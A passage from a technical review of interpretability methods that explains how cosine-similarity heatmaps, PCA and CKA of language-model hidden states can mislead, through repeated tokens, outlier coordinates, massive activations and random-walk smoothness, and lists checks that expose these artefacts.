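The second-last row shows that the grid can remain when most of the ability is lost, so the grid alone does not produce correct predictions. Park and colleagues had rejected copying because accuracy rose more slowly than it would if the model needed to see a word only once or twice, but this rules out only very efficient copying. Arditi's account does not explain why the grid appears only after many tokens, when previous-token heads work from the start of a text.

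Other interventions suggest that the directions containing the grid do matter. Park and colleagues moved the last word's hidden state to another word's location on the first two components. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 57% of cases, up from 17% without the change. Ransome (2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) removed three directions that captured most of the grid across ten walks. The probability on valid words fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute.

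These results don't establish that the model uses the grid as a map. Each average also contains the word's own vector, so moving or removing these directions changes the information about which word it is. An induction head could then look up the wrong word's successors. Ransome also found that the directions changed almost completely when the same words were placed differently on the grid, which is expected if the directions came from mixing neighbours.

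Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and an inferred structure operate together. They alternated stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk over the same 16 words, and found the grid and the ring in different principal components. They say an induction circuit would produce one blended shape. That is plausible, but the right angle between the grid and ring subspaces is not evidence, because principal components are always at right angles. Their normalised energy for the ring also rose slightly as the context grew, from 0.79 to 0.83, whereas a closer match to the graph should have lowered it.

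They also copied the final hidden state from one walk into another. In late layers, this transferred the preference for the first graph, even for pairs of words that had not occurred in the second walk. But a long first walk would almost certainly have contained those pairs, so an induction circuit could have supplied them. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides a better test. In its walks on a hidden grid, each location emits one of four words at random. The paper reports that the model distinguished neighbours from non-neighbours in tests on pairs that had not occurred before. Recalling exact pairs can't explain this, although a head that treats words with similar neighbours as interchangeable might.

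Even if the models infer the graph, they have trouble using it for anything else. Lepori and colleagues found that open models predicted valid words when they continued the walk directly, but often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards. The geometry of the activations matched the graph equally well in both cases. When a few examples defined a rule such as "move two steps down", accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was about 40% at best. Some models exceeded 75% when the coordinates were stated. On balance, the evidence favours copying as the main mechanism for the original task, with some role for the directions that contain the graph.

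### Spots and stripes from repeated tokens

Park and colleagues' averages give each word one row. With one row per position, the same text would produce a very different heatmap. Any two occurrences of a word share that word's vector, so each pair makes a bright spot on each side of the diagonal. A common word such as "the" that occurs 20 times makes 380 of these spots, where its rows and columns cross. A repeated phrase makes a short stripe.

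In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) saw such spots in the outputs of BERT's attention heads. They computed the inner products between all 128 tokens in a text and kept the highest. In one last-layer head, many of these joined identical words across the whole text. For example, "airport" at position 109 matched "airport" at positions 1, 111 and 117, and "airports" at positions 29 and 64. In other heads in the layer, the highest products tended to join tokens closer together, often in the same sentence.

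Repetition can look like a periodic position code. If a square grid is coloured like a chessboard, each step of a walk changes colour, so a word can return only after an even number of steps. On the 4-by-4 grid, a third of the similarity matrix's cells two steps from the main diagonal compare a word with itself. This share is about 13% at even distances far from the diagonal and zero at every odd distance. Averaging along each diagonal would therefore show a clear period of two even if the hidden states contained no position information.

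The simplest remedy is to blank out every cell that compares identical tokens. This keeps the cells that compare related words, such as "airport" and "airports", and it can leave large gaps in the matrix. Another remedy is to subtract each token's average hidden state at that layer before computing the similarities. The average should come from other texts. If it comes from the same text, the hidden state of a token that occurs once becomes zero, and the two hidden states of a token that occurs twice become exact opposites, with similarity -1. If the analyst can choose the input, a text without repeated tokens avoids the problem.

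Some similarity between copies will remain after the subtraction, because their contexts also affect their hidden states. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that token statistics predict the output of some duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, much better than they predict the output of induction heads. Subtracting token averages should therefore remove much of what duplicate-token heads add but leave most of what induction heads retrieve from the text.

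## Patterns that mislead, and the checks that expose them

### A few coordinates that dominate the cosine

A single coordinate can produce the high baseline that centring is meant to remove. If every hidden state has the value 10 in one coordinate, and its remaining coordinates form a unit vector orthogonal to those of every other state, the cosine similarity between any two different states is 100/101, or about 0.99.

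In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found something close to this in four models from 2018 and 2019. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average similarity of 500,000 random token pairs. They then removed the largest contributors and measured how well similarities computed from the remaining coordinates explained the variation in the original ones (r²).

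| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from one coordinate | r² without the top one | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In these layers, a heatmap would mostly reflect one to three coordinates, but the models' predictions depended less on those coordinates. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed. The difference between the coordinates' effect on the heatmap and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

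Centring removes an outlier coordinate that is always 10, but not one that varies between tokens. Suppose the coordinate is 8 for half the tokens and 12 for the rest. After centring, it is -2 or 2, and the similarities are 0.8 within each half and -0.8 between the halves, so the heatmap shows two strong categories. Standardising centres each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation. If the rest of each vector is spread evenly over 767 other coordinates, this shrinks the similarities to about 0.001 in magnitude. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same limitation in real models. Centring alone didn't help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, whereas standardising brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer.

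Researchers have also tried removing the seven leading principal components. This is risky for work on position, because the leading components often contain the pattern under study. For example, six components hold 95% of the variance in Haiku's character-count averages, so removing seven would delete the curve those averages form.

Newer models also have high baseline similarities. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports average similarities between random pairs of 0.35 for a Llama model, 0.62 for a Qwen model and 0.21 for a Mistral model. A linear classifier could detect distinctions that a search for the most similar vectors missed, and centring made almost no difference to that search. A blank heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states lack structure. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text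 Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text-embedding model.

### Why the first token has its own row and column

Some outliers occur in only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024) found that at most four of about 40,000 numbers in a hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B were far larger than the rest. The two largest were about 2,600 and 1,500, compared with a median of 0.2. These outliers always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only in the first token and the first full stop or newline.

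Many uncentred heatmaps have a dark cross along the top and left edges because the first token's vector lies almost entirely in the plane of two coordinates, where its entries are very large. If all 4,096 entries of another token's vector had the same size, its similarity to the first token would be at most 0.02. The first full stop has the same two large entries, so its similarity to the first token is close to 1, which makes an isolated bright cell in the dark cross. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has such large entries. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, some commas, full stops and words such as "of" have them too, and bright spots appear wherever the rows and columns of these tokens cross.

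A first token with a very long activation vector also shifts the overall mean, so centring makes the other tokens look alike (see the section on average hidden states). The analyst therefore has to drop the first token before centring.

Summaries based on inner products suffer even more. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, derive a lower bound on the leading eigenvalue of the uncentred Gram matrix. That eigenvalue is the largest total squared projection of the hidden states onto any single direction. Choosing the first token's own direction gives

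M + Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ,

where M is the first token's squared length and θᵢ is the angle between it and token i. If the first token has length 1,000 and each of 999 others has length 1, M is a million and the others have a total squared length of 999, so one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total. Removing a single feed-forward contribution to the first token of LLaMA3 8B prevented the collapse into one direction. Eliasof's finding that the effective rank of hidden states is lowest at an intermediate layer may partly have the same cause.

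Current models still have massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that one or two early modules add the large values and a few late modules cancel them. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, the values appear at layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36. Mao, Chen and colleagues report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward module controls whether a token develops them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the direction then stays stable, which makes the hidden states less diverse.

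The affected layers differ between models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) studies attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning and usually have massive activations. Llama has a fully developed sink at the first layer measured, while Qwen3.6 repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states. A dark cross could therefore appear in one layer and disappear in the next.

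Large values can also cause numerical errors. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma 3 that exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number that float16 can store. Computing a vector's length involves squaring its values, and the square of any value above 256 exceeds this limit, so 32-bit precision is safer for this step.

### Waves that come from smoothness alone

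Shinn (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth or are shifted copies of each other. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) compares this with photographs, whose principal components are also waves because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) links the components to waves in physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere.

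The simplest case is a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a new random step. Random steps in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so we treat them as exactly perpendicular and assume each has length 1. The inner product of the vectors after s and t steps is then the number of steps they share, min(s, t). Dividing each vector by its number of steps gives a running average without changing its direction, so the walk has the same similarity matrix as the running averages in the section on transformers without position encodings.

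The waves appear after centring:

1. The centred Gram matrix K of a walk with T points has entries min(s, t) minus the means of row s and column t, plus the overall mean.
2. Take the second difference down a column, K(s+1, t) - 2K(s, t) + K(s-1, t). Since min(s, t) rises by 1 per step until s = t and then stays flat, its second difference is -1 at s = t and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the row mean adds 1/T everywhere.
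3. Let v be an eigenvector of K with a positive eigenvalue λ. Its entries sum to zero because of the centring, so the 1/T terms cancel and the second difference of Kv is -v.
4. Because Kv = λv, the second difference of v is -v/λ. Sines and cosines have this property, and the ends of the list allow only cosines that complete a whole number of half cycles.

In a long random walk, the first three principal components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, and plotting all three gives a smooth twisted curve. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that plotting any of the walk's principal components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by combining waves of different frequencies.

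Several results are weaker evidence of a special code than they seem, because a random walk can produce similar ones. Six components hold 91% of a random walk's variance, close to the 95% for Haiku's character counts. Faint ringing can also arise by chance. In a long walk, the centred similarity between the first point and later points falls to -0.61 about three quarters of the way along, then rises to -0.50 at the end. The interventions on Haiku's count are much better evidence than either the variance share or the ringing.

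A helix with more than one turn is harder to explain by smoothness. The helix needs a sine and a cosine of the same frequency with about equal variance, and both must be stronger than most slower waves. In a random walk, each frequency has only one wave, which is weaker than all the slower ones. GPT-2's position table has both waves at a dominant frequency, so its helix is more than a by-product of smoothness.

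Another artefact comes from small differences in timing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers brain cells that all respond with the same bump-shaped signal z(t), scaled by aᵢ for cell i. Without any shifts, the responses need only one dimension. If cell i's response is shifted by a small time τᵢ, it becomes approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

and the slope z′ appears as a second component. The coordinates of a hidden state could create the same illusion if they all responded to the end of a sentence, but some did so a token or two earlier than others.

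The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* warns that plots of hidden states from layer to layer have the same problem, since each layer adds an update to the residual stream. A component can peak in the middle layers even if those layers do nothing special. A commenter replied that such curves can still be informative. If a process develops in stages, the second component's turning point tends to fall halfway through that development, even when that isn't halfway through in time. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only partly proved it.

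Another commenter suggested comparing the eigenvalues with those of permuted data. Permuting whole vectors would leave the eigenvalues unchanged, because they do not depend on row order. Permuting each coordinate separately would change them, but it would also destroy the smoothness, so even a random walk would pass the test. A stricter comparison would take the differences between successive vectors, flip the signs of a random half, and add them up again. This produces random walks with the same step lengths as the data.

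### Blocks caused by a few examples

The best-documented misleading block appears in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), which used CKA to compare all pairs of layers in image-recognition networks. In networks that were large for their training data, the heatmap had a large bright square, as if many consecutive layers contained nearly the same representation. Removing the first principal component from the hidden states greatly weakened the square.

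The same researchers, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, later found the cause of the block and reported it in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They projected every test image onto the first component. Most projections were small, but a few, from images that looked alike, were orders of magnitude larger. These images had blue backgrounds in one trained network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights. Excluding the 10% of images with the largest projections removed the block in all three networks tested, and in one of them excluding 1% was enough.

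A single example with a very long vector can make two layers look almost identical under CKA. Suppose that in both layers, one of 1,000 images has a vector of length 100, at right angles to all the others, which have length 1. Its entry in each Gram matrix is 10,000. CKA before centring is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, divided by the product of their sizes. That sum is at least 10,000² = 100 million. Even if the other 999 vectors in each layer are all parallel, they add only 999² = 998,001 to each matrix's squared size. The two layers therefore have a similarity of at least 0.99, however differently they represent the other 999 images.

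The first token could have the same effect in transformers. In Qwen3 8B, its massive activations stay nearly constant from layer 7 to layer 34, so a CKA heatmap that includes first tokens should show a bright block over those layers even if the other tokens change a lot. In a heatmap of cosine similarities between tokens, a long vector can directly affect only its own row and column, unless the analyst centres or averages the vectors first.

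Averaging can also mislead in models like LLaMA2-7B. If the first full stop falls at position 12 in 2% of texts, and its hidden state is 100 times as long as an ordinary one, it contributes a vector twice the ordinary length to that position's average, while the ordinary tokens together contribute at most one ordinary length. Positions where the first sentence often ends would then look alike. Scaling each hidden state to length one before averaging would remove this effect, but leaving out the first token, as Song and Zhong did, does not.

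Nguyen and colleagues argue that the block is more than an artefact, because solid blue images strongly activated the network that responded most strongly to blue backgrounds. The block therefore reflects a real sensitivity to a common feature of the images, but it does not show that the layers process most images in the same way. However, they could also remove the block by changing the training, without making the network less accurate on new images.

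### When rescaling changes the similarities

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarities in some linear recommender systems can change while the predictions stay the same. These systems give each user and each item a vector, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying every item's first coordinate by 3 and dividing every user's first coordinate by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the two items' similarity becomes 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate instead makes it -0.8.

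Training may or may not fix the scale, depending on the penalty used to keep the numbers small. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices leaves the scale free, and one permitted scaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Separate penalties on the two matrices give a unique scaling, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the most meaningful one. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. With the items sorted by group, the heatmaps differed greatly between equally valid scalings.

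*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is real but limited to models trained on inner products without normalisation. If training keeps every vector at length one, cosine similarity matches the training objective and the freedom disappears. Steck and colleagues likewise suggest training on cosine similarity, and say layer normalisation may help. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but do not prove this.

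The objection that rescaling makes similarities arbitrary applies to only some parts of a transformer. In the residual stream, rescaling one coordinate changes the length by which layer normalisation divides each hidden state, so later weights cannot fully undo it. But attention depends on the inner products of queries and keys. If a model doesn't normalise its queries and keys, multiplying one coordinate of every query by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every key by 3 changes no attention weight. (With RoPE, both coordinates of a rotated pair need the same factor.) The similarities among a head's keys are therefore partly arbitrary in such a model. Weight decay, a common training penalty that applies to each matrix separately, would tend to fix the scale.

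Query–key comparisons, such as those for Haiku's boundary heads, are safer because rescaling cannot change the inner products. It can change only the vector lengths used to divide each row and column when computing cosines. Plotting the inner products beside the cosines would show whether a ridge depends on those lengths.

Even when activations have a unique scale, the model doesn't necessarily use their cosine similarity. In Haiku, for example, the representations of character count and line width matched only weakly until a boundary head's matrices transformed them.

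### The checks

| Check | What it can rule out | What could still explain the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens before running the model | Topics, phrases and sentence structure | Heads that average over overlapping tokens |
| Run an untrained copy of the network | An effect of the architecture alone, if the copy lacks the pattern | A learned by-product that the model doesn't use |
| Drop the first token and other very long vectors | A few massive activations | Outlier coordinates in all tokens |
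| Centre | A component shared by all vectors | Coordinates with very high variance |
| Standardise | A few high-variance coordinates | Smoothness |
| Re-sort the rows | A confusion of order with category | Categories that follow the order closely |
| Compare averages from separate sets of texts | Leftover words from particular texts | A format common to all the texts |
| Compare with random walks of equal step length | Smoothness alone | Repeated words or formats |
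| Intervene on the subspace | A pattern that has no effect on the output | Other information in the same subspace |

Shuffling the rows of a finished matrix, unlike shuffling the tokens, requires no new run of the model. It gives a baseline for any numerical score of the pattern, such as the adjacency score, which is about 0.5 for a random matrix. But this check shows only that the order matters, which is also true when the topic changes slowly. Shuffling the tokens gives the model unfamiliar text, so a pattern that disappears may have depended on normal text without being an artefact.

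An untrained copy used for comparison needs the same architecture and the same scale of initial weights as the trained model. Models without positional encodings (NoPE) have a band in their similarity matrices before training, so a band in a trained NoPE model is not evidence of learning.

Standardising can hide real structure. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position, so reducing their influence also reduces some information about position. The matrix is therefore worth plotting both before and after standardising. The mean and standard deviations should come from a large, separate set of texts, excluding each text's first token.

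Re-sorting by word frequency is useful, as well as by position and category. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines between BERT's hidden states understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. If a list happens to run from common to rare words, this effect could look like a gradual change in the code.

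Comparing separate texts is the best quick check for a position code, but a bright corner cell, where their first tokens are compared, is not evidence of a code for the other positions. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of different texts had an average similarity above 0.99, while tokens at other positions averaged 0.62 and 0.56, respectively.

Interventions can also mislead if they set a component to zero. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values instead left accuracy unchanged, so accuracy didn't depend on variation in them. Removing a principal component that contains a massive activation could therefore ruin the predictions even if the component's link to position played no part. Replacing the component with its average avoids this problem.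 The control should also remove about as much variance as the component contains, because a few random directions usually contain very little.
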